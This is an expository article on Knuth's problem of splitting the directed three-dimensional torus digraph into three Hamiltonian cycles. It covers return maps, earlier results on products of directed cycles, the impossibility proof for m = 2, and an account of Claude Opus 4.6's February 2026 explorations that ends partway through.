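# Knuth's problem of splitting a three-dimensional modular digraph into three Hamiltonian cycles

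## The problem and the ideas needed to follow its solutions

Knuth's decomposition problem is a question in graph theory about a network of points joined by arrows. The points are all the triples (i, j, k) of whole numbers from 0 to m−1. Three arrows leave each triple, leading to the triples in which i, j or k is larger by 1, with m−1 wrapping around to 0. The problem is to find a method that, for every m greater than 2, divides all the arrows among three closed routes, each of which visits every triple exactly once.

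The problem comes from Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford University. He came across it while writing about Hamiltonian cycles for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*, and had an answer for m = 3 but no general one (Knuth 2026, *Claude's Cycles*). In late February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, found a rule for odd m, and Knuth proved it correct. Other people and models settled even m in March. By September the corresponding theorem had been proved in every dimension for all m ≥ 3.

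### The digraph and its cycles

All arithmetic here is modulo m. The only numbers are 0 to m−1, and adding 1 to m−1 gives 0, as on a clock with m hours. Knuth uses the word "bump" for adding 1 to a coordinate in this way.

A digraph, or directed graph, is a set of points, called vertices, with one-way links, called arcs, between some of them. Park (2026) calls the problem's digraph D_3(m) in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*. It has m³ vertices and 3m³ arcs. It is called a torus, the mathematical name for the surface of a ring, because every direction wraps round on itself.

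For m = 3, one can picture the digraph as a stack of three square sheets, one for each value of i. Each sheet holds nine points, with j numbering the rows and k the columns. From any point, one arc leads to the next column, one to the next row, and one to the same place on the next sheet. From the last column, row or sheet, the arc goes back to the first. If we write 120 for (1, 2, 0), the arcs out of 120 go to 220, 100 and 121, and the arcs into it come from 020, 110 and 122. The digraph has 27 points and 81 arcs.

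A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along the arcs that visits every vertex exactly once. The name honours the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, who, as Knuth (2025), in *Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles*, relates, devised a game about routes along the edges of a dodecahedron. D_3(3) has exactly 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles, by Knuth's count. The first of them in numerical order starts at 000 and bumps these coordinates in turn:

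kkjkkjkki, then jkjjkjjki, then kkjkkjkki

The route begins 000, 001, 002, 012. Each group of nine letters covers the nine points of one sheet, and its last letter, i, leads to the next sheet. The route enters the second sheet at 120 and the third at 210, and its last step returns to 000.

So single Hamiltonian cycles are plentiful. A decomposition is harder to find because it must put every arc in exactly one of three Hamiltonian cycles. The cycle above uses 27 of the 81 arcs, and the other 54 would have to form two more Hamiltonian cycles. Knuth asked for "a general decomposition of the arcs into three directed m³-cycles" for all m > 2 (none exists for m = 2). The difficulty is finding a general one. A computer can search for a decomposition one value of m at a time, but covering every m > 2 requires a rule and a proof that it works.

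### One permutation at each vertex

Each of the three cycles leaves every vertex once, and no two of them may leave by the same arc. The three cycles therefore bump three different coordinates at each vertex, and there are six ways to arrange this: 012, 021, 102, 120, 201 and 210. The digits 0, 1 and 2 stand for bumping i, j and k, and they are listed in the order of cycles 0, 1 and 2. For example, 201 means that cycle 0 bumps k, cycle 1 bumps i and cycle 2 bumps j. A direction rule assigns one of these six permutations to every vertex.

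There are 6²⁷ direction rules for m = 3, about 10²¹, and 6¹²⁵ for m = 5, about 10⁹⁷. Very few of them work. Knuth found that D_3(3) has 4,554 decompositions. Each gives six direction rules, one for each way of numbering its three cycles, so 27,324 rules work, or about one in 3.7 × 10¹⁶.

A direction rule can fail by sending two arcs of one cycle to the same vertex. If cycle 0 bumps i at 011 and j at 101, both arcs end at 111. Cycle 0 has only 27 arcs, so it then misses some other vertex.

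A rule can also fail without any collision if the arcs of a "cycle" form several separate loops. This happens with the simplest rule, 012 at every vertex. Cycle 0 always bumps i, so when m = 3 it goes from 011 to 111, then 211, then back to 011. For general m, each of the rule's three "cycles" consists of m² loops of length m. Park starts from this rule in a construction for odd m, and it is also a convenient example for seeing how far the effects of a small change extend.

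Suppose m = 3 and we exchange the directions of cycles 0 and 1 at vertex 000. Cycle 0 now goes from 000 to 010. But it already had an arc into 010 from 210, so we must make the same exchange at 210. That sends cycle 0 from 210 to 220, where it already had an arc from 120. A third exchange, at 120, sends cycle 0 to 100. The chain closes there because the first exchange removed the old arc into 100, which came from 000. For general m, such a chain has m vertices.

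Cycle 0's three loops among the vertices with k = 0 have now merged into one loop of nine. But if one makes the same exchange at all nine of these vertices, cycle 0 bumps j there instead of i and splits into three loops of three again. The exchange at any one vertex is the same in both cases, so one must follow the whole route to count the loops.

For the same reason, a pattern that works for one m can fail for the next. Knuth read the 27-vertex cycle above as a rule in which the coordinate to increment depends only on whether each of i, j and i+j+k (modulo m) is 0, m−1 or in between. For m = 5, the rule gives a cycle that returns to its start after 75 steps and misses 50 of the 125 vertices.

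### Layers and the return map

The problem is tractable because every arc raises the sum s = i+j+k, taken modulo m, by 1, whichever coordinate the arc increments. The vertices therefore fall into m layers according to s, and every arc leads from one layer to the next, with the last leading back to layer 0. (Knuth's note calls a layer a fiber.) Each layer has m² vertices, because i and j can each take any of m values, and together with s they determine k. For m = 3, layer 0 consists of 000, 012, 021, 102, 111, 120, 201, 210 and 222.

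Start at a vertex of layer 0 and follow one of the three cycles. After m steps the route is in layer 0 again, usually at a different vertex. The return map F is the map that takes the first vertex to the second. For a cycle whose arcs do not collide:

**The cycle is Hamiltonian exactly when its return map is a single cycle of length m² on layer 0.**

Along any closed loop of the cycle's arcs, s goes up by 1 at each step, so the loop visits layer 0 exactly once every m steps. Its successive visits there are v, F(v), F(F(v)) and so on, which make up one loop of F. Every vertex of layer 0 lies on some loop of arcs, and every loop of arcs meets layer 0, so the loops of arcs and the loops of F match one to one, and each loop of arcs is m times as long as the matching loop of F. A loop of arcs therefore contains all m³ vertices exactly when the matching loop of F contains all m² vertices of layer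 0.

For m = 101, this reduces the vertices to account for from 1,030,301 to 10,201. It also leaves out the steady climb from layer to layer, which carries no information.

The calculation on layer 0 also rules out collisions, by another short argument of Park's. If F is a single cycle, it never sends two vertices to the same place. The step from layer 0 to layer 1 cannot do so either, since vertices that merge stay merged. The two layers have the same size, so this step matches their vertices one to one. The remaining steps together therefore never merge two vertices, and the same reasoning applies to the step from layer 1 to layer 2, and so on to the last.

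Knuth's own proof for odd m relies on the regular spacing of the visits to a layer. Two other proofs also rely on the return map. Reitbauer's *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* (2026) covers odd m, and *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), generated by the OpenAI model GPT-5.4 Pro, covers even m ≥ 8.

### The two-dimensional problem

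The return map is enough to settle the two-coordinate version of the problem. The vertices are pairs (x, y), each with two outgoing arcs, and the task is to split the 2m² arcs into two Hamiltonian cycles. A layer is the set of m pairs with the same x+y. The return-map argument still applies, with m in place of m².

In the solution given by Park (2026) in *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori*, cycle A bumps x when x+y = 0 and bumps y otherwise. Cycle B bumps the other coordinate at each vertex. Between one visit to layer 0 and the next, cycle A bumps x once, so its return map is x → x+1. Cycle B bumps x in the other m−1 steps, and since m−1 ≡ −1 (mod m), its return map is x → x−1. Both maps run through all m values of x before they repeat, so both cycles are Hamiltonian for every m ≥ 2.

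For m = 3 the two cycles are:

A: 00 → 10 → 11 → 12 → 22 → 20 → 21 → 01 → 02 → 00

B: 00 → 01 → 11 → 21 → 22 → 02 → 12 → 10 → 20 → 00

The vertices of layer 0 are 00, 12 and 21. Cycle A visits them in the order x = 0, 1, 2, and cycle B visits them in the order x = 0, 2, 1. Cycle B is the nine-vertex loop that the three exchanges produced in D_3(3), with the final 0 of each vertex left off.

We can also list every solution in two dimensions, using an observation that *Arc-disjoint hamiltonian paths in Cartesian products of directed cycles* (Darijani, Miraftab and Morris, 2022) traces to R. A. Rankin. Suppose a Hamiltonian cycle bumps x at (x, y), which takes it to (x+1, y). The only other arc into (x+1, y) comes from bumping y at (x+1, y−1). The cycle enters each vertex only once, so it must bump x at (x+1, y−1) too. That vertex is in the same layer as (x, y), and repeating the step goes all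 the way round the layer. The choice at one vertex therefore determines the choice at all m vertices of its layer.

That leaves 2^m candidates, since each layer has two options. If a candidate bumps x in r of the m layers, its return map is x → x+r, which is a single cycle exactly when r and m have no common factor. The leftover arcs bump x in m−r layers, and m−r has a common factor with m exactly when r does. So in two dimensions, the arcs left over from any Hamiltonian cycle form another Hamiltonian cycle. For m = 3 there are six Hamiltonian cycles, which pair off into three decompositions. For m = 4, a candidate that bumps x in two of the four layers gives two cycles of length eight.

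In three dimensions the forcing disappears. Each vertex has three incoming arcs, and if a cycle uses one of them, the vertices at the start of the other two still have two possible directions each. In a solution, the choice of which coordinate to bump must vary within at least one layer. If it depended on the layer alone, the return map would shift every vertex of layer 0 by the same amount. After m shifts every vertex would be back where it began, so no loop in layer 0 could be longer than m, but the problem needs one of length m². Counting the loops when the choice varies within a layer requires a slightly better tool.

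### Counting loops by the total shift

A number is a unit modulo m if it has no common factor with m other than 1. Repeatedly adding a unit modulo m reaches every number from 0 to m−1 before returning to the start. The units modulo 10 are 1, 3, 7 and 9.

Two coordinates are enough to name a vertex of layer 0, so a return map in three dimensions acts on pairs (x, y). In the convenient cases it has the form

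F(x, y) = (x + a, y + f(x)),

where a is a unit and f(x) is a number that depends on x only. Then:

**F is a single cycle of length m² exactly when the total shift Δ = f(0) + f(1) + … + f(m−1) is a unit modulo m.**

Because a is a unit, applying F repeatedly takes x through each of its m values once and returns it to its starting value after m steps. Over those steps, each of f(0), …, f(m−1) is added to y once, so y moves by Δ. Every further m steps move y by Δ again. The route therefore visits all m values of y at the starting x, and with them all m² pairs, exactly when repeatedly adding Δ reaches every value modulo m, that is, when Δ is a unit. If Δ is not a unit, F splits into gcd(Δ, m) loops of equal length.

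Park describes x as a clock and y as the record of what the clock carries over, as in an odometer. With m = 10, a = 1, and f(x) equal to 1 at x = 9 and 0 elsewhere, F is a two-digit counter that runs from 00 to 99, with x as the units digit. Its total shift is 1. If y also went up at a second value of x, the total shift would be 2, which shares a factor with 10, and the counter would split into two loops of 50 states each. With m = 9 or m = 11, a total shift of 2 would still give a single loop.

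The three-dimensional problem shows the same difference between odd and even m. One of the cycles in Reitbauer's construction has the return map (i, j) → (i + f(j), j − 2), where f(j) is 1 at j = 2 and j = m−1 and 0 elsewhere, except that f(2) = 2 when m = 3, because the two positions coincide. Here j is the clock. For odd m, its step, −2, and the total shift, 2, are both units, so the cycle is Hamiltonian. With m = 5, j runs through 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 in each round of five steps, and i rises by 2 per round, so successive rounds start at i = 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. The five rounds cover all 25 vertices of layer 0. For even m, a step of −2 never changes whether j is odd or even, so no loop can cover more than half of the layer.

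The same proof works when x ranges over any set of L points, not just numbers, provided that some map T permutes them in a single cycle. The map (x, y) → (T(x), y + f(x)) is then a single cycle of length mL exactly when the sum of f over all L points is a unit. Park uses this more general test to go from one dimension to the next, with T as a Hamiltonian cycle already found and y as the new coordinate.

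## What was known before 2026

D_3(m) is a Cartesian product of directed cycles, a family of digraphs that mathematicians had studied since the 1970s. The directed cycle C_n has vertices 0 to n−1, with an arc from each number to the next and from n−1 back to 0. The product C_a × C_b has vertices (x, y), with x taken modulo a and y modulo b. Two arcs leave each vertex, one adding 1 to x and the other adding 1 to y. Products of more cycles work the same way, so D_3(m) is C_m × C_m × C_m. Much of the earlier work was on finding a single Hamiltonian cycle in products whose cycles could differ in length, which is a weaker requirement than a decomposition into Hamiltonian cycles.

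### Two directed cycles

Some products of two directed cycles have no Hamiltonian cycle at all. C_3 × C_4 is one of them, by Rankin's forcing argument: a cycle that bumps x at one vertex must also do so at the vertex one higher in x and one lower in y. With equal lengths, this chain of forced choices covers only one layer. In C_3 × C_4 it leads from 00 through

00, 13, 22, 01, 10, 23, 02, 11, 20, 03, 12, 21

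and back to 00. These are all twelve vertices, so a Hamiltonian cycle would have to bump x everywhere or y everywhere. But then it would close up after three steps or four.

Trotter and Erdös (1978), in *When the Cartesian Product of Directed Cycles is Hamiltonian*, found the exact condition for two factors. Let d be the greatest common divisor of a and b. Then:

**C_a × C_b has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when d is at least 2 and d = d₁ + d₂ for some positive d₁ and d₂ such that d₁ has no common factor with a, and d₂ has none with b.**

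The sum x+y is now defined only modulo d, so there are d layers, each with ab/d vertices. The forcing reaches every vertex of a layer before returning to its start, so the cycle bumps the same coordinate throughout each layer. If it bumps x in d₁ layers and y in d₂, then every d steps move it by d₁ in x and d₂ in y. The cycle is Hamiltonian when these moves take it to all ab/d vertices of a layer before it repeats, and Trotter and Erdös show that this happens exactly when the condition above holds.

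The condition rarely fails once a and b have a common factor. Trotter and Erdös note that suitable d₁ and d₂ always exist when d is between 2 and 15. The first failure has d = 16, with a = 880 = 2⁴·5·11 and b = 4368 = 2⁴·3·7·13. Both d₁ and d₂ must be odd, which leaves eight ways to split 16, and in each one either d₁ shares a factor with 880 or d₂ shares a factor with 4368. For example, 1 + 15 fails because 15 and 4368 are both divisible by 3, and 5 + 11 fails because 5 divides 880. The product has 3,843,840 vertices, and Noguchi and Zamfirescu prove in *Non-Hamiltonian Cartesian products of two even dicycles* that every smaller product of two even directed cycles has a Hamiltonian cycle.

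A decomposition asks for more. The arcs left over from the first cycle bump x in d₂ layers and y in d₁, so the same test must also hold with d₁ and d₂ exchanged. When a = b the second test follows from the first, but with unequal lengths it can fail. In C_3 × C_6, d is 3, and the only split that passes is d₁ = 2, d₂ = 1. One of the resulting Hamiltonian cycles is:

00 → 10 → 20 → 21 → 01 → 11 → 12 → 22 → 02 → 03 → 13 → 23 → 24 → 04 → 14 → 15 → 25 → 05 → 00

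The leftover arcs starting from 00 give 00 → 01 → 02 → 12 → 13 → 14 → 24 → 25 → 20 → 00, which closes after nine steps. The other nine vertices form a second loop. Every Hamiltonian cycle of C_3 × C_6 leaves arcs that form more than one loop, so the product has a Hamiltonian cycle but no decomposition. In *Multiple-Ply Hamiltonian Graphs and Digraphs*, Keating (1985) settled the general question for two directions by determining when a digraph whose arcs come from two generators of an abelian group (two fixed steps that together reach every vertex) has two Hamiltonian cycles with no arc in common.

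*Hamiltonicity after reversing the directed edges at a vertex* (Morris, 2023) uses a quick way to count loops in two dimensions, due to Stephen Curran. It applies to any set of arcs with one into and one out of each vertex. The set forms a single loop exactly when the total number of times its loops go round the x direction and the total for the y direction have no common factor. The Hamiltonian cycle above increases x 12 times and y 6 times, so it goes round 12/3 = 4 times in x and 6/6 = 1 time in y. The leftover arcs go round twice in each direction, and they form two loops.

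The test works because the product can be drawn on a torus without edges crossing, so its disjoint cycles must run parallel. Disjoint cycles in three dimensions need not be parallel, because one layer of D_3(m) can contain cycles that increment only j while the next contains cycles that increment only k.

### Three directed cycles

A product of two directed cycles may have no Hamiltonian cycle, depending on their lengths. Curran and David Witte proved in 1985, as Park recounts, that a product of three or more directed cycles always has one if each length is at least 2. For example, C_3 × C_4 × C_5 has a Hamiltonian cycle, even though the product of any two of its factors does not.

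A Hamiltonian path that starts in layer 0 of D_3(m) takes m³−1 steps, so it must end in layer m−1. *Hamiltonian Paths in Cartesian Powers of Directed Cycles* proves that, for any chosen start in layer 0, every vertex of layer m−1 is the end of some Hamiltonian path. The theorem holds for products of three or more directed cycles of equal length.

Even a second cycle costs almost nothing. Take the two-dimensional decomposition from the previous section, in the coordinates j and k, and call its cycles A and B. Then direct the three cycles of D_3(m) as follows:

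- Cycle 0 bumps i in layer 0 and follows A in the other layers.
- Cycle 1 follows A in layer 0 and bumps i in the other layers.
- Cycle 2 follows B everywhere.

In each round of m steps, cycle 0 raises i by 1 and moves m−1 places along A, which has m² places. Since m−1 has no common factor with m², cycle 0 returns to its start only after m² rounds, by which time it has visited all m³ vertices. Cycle 1 lowers i by 1 and moves one place along A in each round, so it is Hamiltonian too. This is again Keating's two-factor problem, for the product of C_m with a directed cycle of length m².

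Cycle 2, however, never bumps i and consists of m separate loops, one in each sheet. So by 1985 two of the three Hamiltonian cycles could easily be constructed for every m, but getting the third at the same time was difficult.

Keating's theorem cannot supply the third cycle because it covers only two generators, and any two fixed steps in D_3(m) reach at most m² of the m³ vertices. Jixiang Meng and Qiongxiang Huang came closer in 1997. According to Park, they gave sufficient conditions for Hamiltonian cycles and decompositions in digraphs built from finite abelian groups, and these conditions are also necessary when two arcs leave each vertex. D_3(m) is built from a finite abelian group, but Park does not say whether any value of m meets the conditions, so they may cover some three-dimensional case. Park still listed the three-factor decomposition as the remaining problem in a March 2026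 paper. In *Identifying Hamilton cycles in the Cartesian product of directed cycles*, Bogdanowicz (2020) constructed one or two arc-disjoint Hamiltonian cycles for any number of factors, under conditions on the lengths.

Another line of work gave up closed routes. Unlike a Hamiltonian cycle, a Hamiltonian path need not return to its start, and this makes room for two of them in digraphs that have no Hamiltonian cycle. In C_3 × C_4 the following two paths share no arc:

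00 → 10 → 20 → 21 → 01 → 11 → 12 → 22 → 02 → 03 → 13 → 23

20 → 00 → 01 → 02 → 12 → 13 → 10 → 11 → 21 → 22 → 23 → 03

Darijani and colleagues proved that every product of two directed cycles has two arc-disjoint Hamiltonian paths, which answered a question Joseph Gallian had asked in 1985. They proved the same for products of four or more directed cycles and for many products of three. In the cases they left open, the three cycles did not all have the same length. When all three have length m, the product is D_3(m), which has two arc-disjoint Hamiltonian cycles for every m, and deleting one arc from each cycle gives the two paths.

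*Two Arc-Disjoint Hamiltonian Paths in Finite Two-Generated Abelian Cayley Digraphs* (Park, May 2026) closed that gap. But even a complete theorem about two paths falls short of solving Knuth's problem, because two paths leave more than a third of the arcs of a three-factor product unused and put no condition on them.

### The same products without arrows

The undirected version of the problem, in which a route may follow each link in either direction, is much older and has been solved. Anton Kotzig proved that the product of two undirected cycles of any lengths splits into two Hamiltonian cycles, and Marsha Foregger extended this to products of several cycles. Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider (1982) proved more generally that if a graph consists of two Hamiltonian cycles with no edge in common, its product with another cycle splits into three Hamiltonian cycles. The result for three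 cycles follows by applying Kotzig's theorem to the first two, then Aubert and Schneider's theorem to their product and the third cycle.

The construction with A and B above applies the same plan to the directed graph, but it fails on cycle 2. The undirected version is easier.

One is that a route can turn back. The undirected version of C_3 × C_4 has a Hamiltonian cycle which goes to and fro across two of its columns and comes home along the third:

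00, 10, 20, 21, 11, 12, 22, 23, 13, 03, 02, 01, 00

The directed product has no arc from 21 to 11 or from 23 to 13, and none of the arcs on the return path from 03 to 00.

Repairs can also be small when the edges have no direction. Suppose one cycle uses two opposite sides of a small square and another cycle uses the other two. The cycles can exchange these four edges, and each still has two edges at every vertex. The exchange may break a cycle into pieces or join pieces, but it changes no edges outside the square. When the edges are directed, a single exchange forces a chain of others. In the simplest direction rule for D_3(m), the chain involves m vertices.

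When m ≥ 3, erasing the arrows from a directed decomposition always gives an undirected one, so Knuth's problem is a stronger form of one already solved. The known undirected decompositions do not help with it, because their cycles can follow some arrows forwards and others backwards.

### Why m = 2 fails

In a separate 1982 paper, Aubert and Schneider also proved that D_3(2) cannot be split into three Hamiltonian cycles. The vertices of D_3(2) are the eight corners of a cube, and each edge of the cube has one arc in each direction. This digraph is small enough to check exhaustively.

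A Hamiltonian cycle of D_3(m) must bump each coordinate a positive multiple of m times, because each coordinate has to change and then end where it began. For m = 2 the cycle has eight steps, so the numbers of bumps are three positive even numbers that add up to 8, which can only be 4, 2 and 2 in some order.

Bumping i twice in a row returns to the same vertex, so a cycle that bumps i four times must do so at every other step. The steps in between must alternate between j and k, because the sequence i, j, i, j returns to its start after four steps. This leaves four cycles, which begin ijik, ikij, jiki and kiji from 000. Another four cycles bump j four times, and four more bump k four times, so D_3(2) has 12 directed Hamiltonian cycles.

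Each coordinate has eight arcs to divide among the three arc-disjoint cycles, so one cycle, I, must bump i four times, another, J, must bump j four times, and the third, K, must bump k four times. These counts are consistent, but having only two layers of four vertices each leads to a contradiction.

Every route alternates between the two layers, so I bumps i at all four vertices of one layer. Likewise, J bumps j throughout one layer, and K bumps k throughout one layer. There are only two layers, so at least two of the three cycles do this in the same layer. The only coordinate left for the third cycle to bump there is its own, so all three do this in the same layer.

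In the other layer, no cycle can bump its own coordinate, because each has already done so four times. At each vertex, I, J and K must therefore bump either j, k and i or k, i and j, respectively. Cycle I needs two bumps of j and two of k, so each arrangement must occur at two vertices.

Now suppose that the first arrangement holds at a vertex v. Cycle I then bumps j at v. If cycle I bumped k at the vertex that differs from v in both j and k, it would arrive at the same place as it does from v, so the first arrangement must hold at that vertex too. Cycle J bumps k at v, so by the same argument the first arrangement must also hold at the vertex that differs from v in both i and k. Repeating these two steps from v reaches all four vertices of the layer. The first arrangement therefore occurs four times or not at all, but it has to occur twice.

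So no three of the 12 cycles are arc-disjoint. The construction above gives two that are, but when m = 2 a third again cannot be added.

### Knuth's question

Knuth met the problem in a draft of section 7.2.2.4 of his book, which he posts online as Pre-Fascicle 8a and updates often. He asked for a generalization of his solution for m = 3 in the answer to one of the draft's exercises. The exercises include research problems, one of which Knuth had rated 46 on his scale from 0 to 50. That problem concerns a different digraph, and Li (2026) solved it in *SB(3,n) has no Hamiltonian cycle when n is even*.

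A natural first attempt is to start from a Hamiltonian cycle that is already known for every m, and split what is left. The obvious candidate is the modular Gray code, a classical way of listing all the triples by bumping one coordinate at a time, which Knuth describes in Volume 4A. Its rule is short. Bump i, except in layer m−1. In that layer, bump k if i = 0 and bump j otherwise. For m = 3 the route begins

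000, 100, 200, 210, 010, 110, 120, 220, 020, 021

and it continues in the same pattern through the triples with k = 1 and k = 2. The return map confirms that this works for every m. Between two visits to layer 0 the cycle bumps i exactly m−1 times, which lowers i by 1, and it bumps k only if i was 1 at the start. In the coordinates i and k, the clock step is −1 and the total shift is 1, and both are units for every m.

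No decomposition contains the Gray code cycle, for any m. Removing it leaves each vertex with two arcs out and two arcs in, as in the two-dimensional problem, so the choice of arc at one vertex again forces the choice at others. The cycle uses every arc that increments i and starts outside layer m−1, so the remaining arcs that increment i all start in that layer.

If m = 3 and one of the two remaining cycles bumps i at 002, it goes to 102. The only other unused arc into 102 comes from 101, by bumping k. The cycle cannot use that arc as well, so at 101 it has to bump i instead. This leads to 201 and forces the same choice at 200, then at 020, 122, 221, 011, 110 and 212, which completes the layer.

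For general m, the chain goes from (i, j, k) to (i+1, j, k−1), except that from i = m−1 it goes to (0, j−1, k). After m steps, i is back where it was, j is lower by 1 and k is higher by 1, so the chain closes only after m² steps, having covered the whole layer. One of the remaining cycles gets all the unused arcs that bump i, and the other gets none, so it can never leave its sheet.

Any construction has to account for all three cycles from the start, but a computer can search for a decomposition for particular values of m. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers found solutions for every m from 4 to 16. The largest, for m = 16, covers 4,096 vertices and 12,288 arcs. Knuth concluded that decompositions were "highly likely" to exist for all m greater than 2.

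That reading was reasonable because the thirteen new values include odd and even numbers, primes, and numbers with several different prime factors, so the obvious arithmetic obstacles could have appeared among them. The failure at m = 2 also depends on having only two layers for three cycles. Still, small experiments on products of directed cycles had been misleading before. Someone who tested pairs of lengths with a common divisor from 2 to 15 would have found a Hamiltonian cycle every time, because the first exception has nearly four million vertices.

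The solutions for individual values of m did not provide a general method. The 4,096 permutations in a solution for m = 16 do not determine a solution for m = 17. Solutions for neighbouring values of m need not resemble each other, since many solutions exist and a search stops at the first one it finds.

Repeating a solution for m like a tile does not give a solution even for multiples of m. Suppose we fill D_3(2m) with eight copies of a solution for m. After m³ steps, each route has gone through the pattern once and moved by a multiple of m in every coordinate. Another m³ steps double that movement to a multiple of 2m, which is 0 modulo 2m, so the route returns to its start after covering at most 2m³ of the 8m³ vertices.

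## The February 2026 session in which Claude found a rule

Stappers had solved the cases m = 4 to 16 one at a time. In late February 2026 he gave the general problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about three weeks earlier. After 31 rounds of experiment, which it called explorations, Claude wrote a program that produced a decomposition for every odd m that it or Stappers tried.

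Knuth dated his note on the result 28 February 2026 and wrote that he had learned of the solution the day before. Stappers sent him the news quickly, so the session probably took place on 27 February or shortly before. Knuth first revised the note on 2 March, when the case of even m was still open, and Willison (2026) quoted its opening on a blog the next day. Knuth revised it again on 6 and 16 March, mainly to add results that other people had sent him, and did not change his account of the session. *From the president* (Rosendahl, 2026), a column in the journal of the TeX Users Group, gives 16 March as the date of the last revision.

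### What Stappers asked for

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words, which consist of a definition of the digraph and a request for a general decomposition for all m > 2. They include no hint about how to find one and no suggestion that odd and even m might behave differently.

He also told Claude to keep a log. Claude worked by writing and running small Python programs, and after every run it had to update a file called plan.md "before doing anything else". Knuth tells the story largely by quoting what Claude wrote as it worked, and describes about half of the 31 explorations individually.

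### Formulas, brute force and serpentines

Claude began by restating the problem as the choice of a permutation at each vertex, which is the direction rule described earlier. It then tried to simplify the choice by allowing only the permutations 012, 120 and 201, so that a single number g(v), equal to 0, 1 or 2, determines the permutation at vertex v. Cycle 0 bumps coordinate g(v), cycle 1 bumps g(v)+1 and cycle 2 bumps g(v)+2, all modulo 3.

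Claude tried linear formulas, g = ai + bj + ck modulo 3 with constants a, b and c, and some simple quadratic ones, but none worked. The case m = 3 shows why linear formulas fail. Bumping i always changes g by a, bumping j changes it by b, and bumping k changes it by c, so the coordinate a cycle bumps determines the one it bumps next. With only three coordinates, the cycle soon repeats a pattern of at most three bumps. After three rounds of the pattern, every coordinate has risen by a multiple of 3 and the cycle is back where the pattern began, so it contains at most nine of the 27 vertices.

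The second exploration was a depth-first search for m = 3, which fills in the permutations one vertex at a time and backs up to try another option whenever it reaches a dead end. Claude gave up on it because it judged the search too slow without a good way to discard bad options early. A computer that checked a billion rules per second would need about 32,000 years to check all 6²⁷ possible rules.

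Claude next turned to two dimensions, where it found what it called a serpentine pattern, [0ᵐ⁻¹1]ᵐ. This means bumping the first coordinate m−1 times and the second once, and doing the whole thing m times. For m = 3 the route is

00 → 10 → 20 → 21 → 01 → 11 → 12 → 22 → 02 → 00

The leftover arcs form a second Hamiltonian cycle, as they always do when both coordinates run modulo m. Knuth was impressed that Claude recognised the digraph as a Cayley digraph (one whose arcs are fixed steps in a group) and wrote the pattern for general m. Oddly, Claude claimed the result only for m = 3.

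In exploration 4 Claude extended the serpentine to three dimensions, which produced the modular Gray code. Its formula had an error in the brackets, which Knuth corrected; as Claude wrote it, the formula gives 15 bumps for m = 3 instead of 27. Claude removed this cycle from the digraph and found that what remained had a "rigid structure making decomposition difficult". In exploration 5 it found some cycles among the remaining arcs, but they could not lead to a solution, because no decomposition contains the Gray code cycle.

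Claude then tried several other approaches. In one, it looked only at the choices to be made in layer m−1, an idea it returned to later in the session. Claude found nothing promising until exploration 15.

### The layers

In exploration 15 Claude found the division into layers, which it called fibers, and labeled each vertex of a layer with the pair (i, j). Bumping i moves the pair by (1, 0), bumping j moves it by (0, 1), and bumping k leaves it unchanged. The task is to decide, for every i, j and s, which cycle makes which of the three moves.

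Claude first let the permutation depend on s alone, which cannot work for any m. A random local search, which starts from an arbitrary rule and improves it by small changes, found solutions for m = 3, but Claude saw no general pattern in them.

Exploration 18 returned to exhaustive search, this time organised by layers. It found a valid decomposition for m = 3 in a tenth of a second, after 10,932 nodes (partly filled-in rules). The earlier search of the same 6²⁷ possibilities had failed. Working by layers helps because any collision occurs between one layer and the next, so a program can reject a bad layer before filling in the others.

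In the solution it found, all nine vertices of layer 0 had the same permutation. This made the solution look less random, and Claude began searching for similar regularities at larger m.

### Simulated annealing

For larger m, Claude used a random search method called simulated annealing. The program starts with any direction rule and gives it a score that measures how far it is from a solution. A natural score for this problem counts the collisions and the extra loops, so a solution has score 0. The program then tries small random changes one at a time, keeping every change that lowers the score and sometimes keeping one that raises it.

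The second part matters because a program that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a rule that every small change makes worse, even when much better rules exist. In the usual version, the program accepts an increase of δ in the cost with probability e^(−δ/T), where T is called the temperature. At T = 2 it accepts an increase of 1 about 61% of the time, and at T = 0.2 less than 1% of the time. The program lowers T gradually, so it explores widely at first and rarely accepts increases later. The name comes from metalworking, where annealing means heating a metal and letting it cool slowly.

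In exploration 20, annealing produced a solution for m = 4 that again had one layer with the same permutation throughout. Exploration 21 took up the serpentine again, now as a map on the pairs (i, j) of a layer:

Q(i, j) = (i+1, j) if i+j ≠ m−1, and (i, j+1) otherwise

Q runs through all m² pairs in a single loop, so a cycle that bumps k in layer 0 and follows Q in the other layers is Hamiltonian, like cycle 0 in the two-cycle construction of the previous section.

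The other two cycles must use the remaining arcs. If one of them always bumps k outside layer 0, it fails because it moves every pair by the same amount in each round. The three cycles must therefore somehow take turns bumping k. Claude concluded that a uniform choice in layer 0, with some version of the serpentine in every other layer, looked promising if and only if m was odd. This is the first difference between odd and even m in Knuth's account.

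Claude then ran annealing on a larger scale. By exploration 24 it had reported solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8, but it could not generalize them. Stappers already had solutions for these values, so Claude's added little. After exploration 25 Claude concluded that annealing "can find solutions but cannot give a general construction", and that it needed "pure math".

That verdict was reasonable because the program's cost function depends only on whether the cycles are right for one value of m. It does not favor rules with a simple description, and most solutions have no such description.

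### A near miss

Claude now considered giving up on layers and thinking directly about what makes a cycle Hamiltonian. In exploration 27 it took the three-dimensional serpentine as cycle 0 and rotated the coordinates i, j and k to get the other two cycles. Claude checked m = 3 to 9 and found that all three cycles were Hamiltonian each time. They had to be, because the serpentine is Hamiltonian for every m and renaming the coordinates does not change that.

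The three cycles together were almost a decomposition. They conflicted at only 3(m−1) of the m³ vertices, all in layer m−1. For m = 9, that is 24 of the 729 vertices.

We can see where the conflicts come from by writing out the three rules. Outside layer m−1, cycle 0 bumps i, cycle 1 bumps j and cycle 2 bumps k, so there is no conflict. Within layer m−1 the rules are:

- Cycle 0 bumps k if i = 0, and j otherwise.
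- Cycle 1 bumps i if j = 0, and k otherwise.
- Cycle 2 bumps j if k = 0, and i otherwise.

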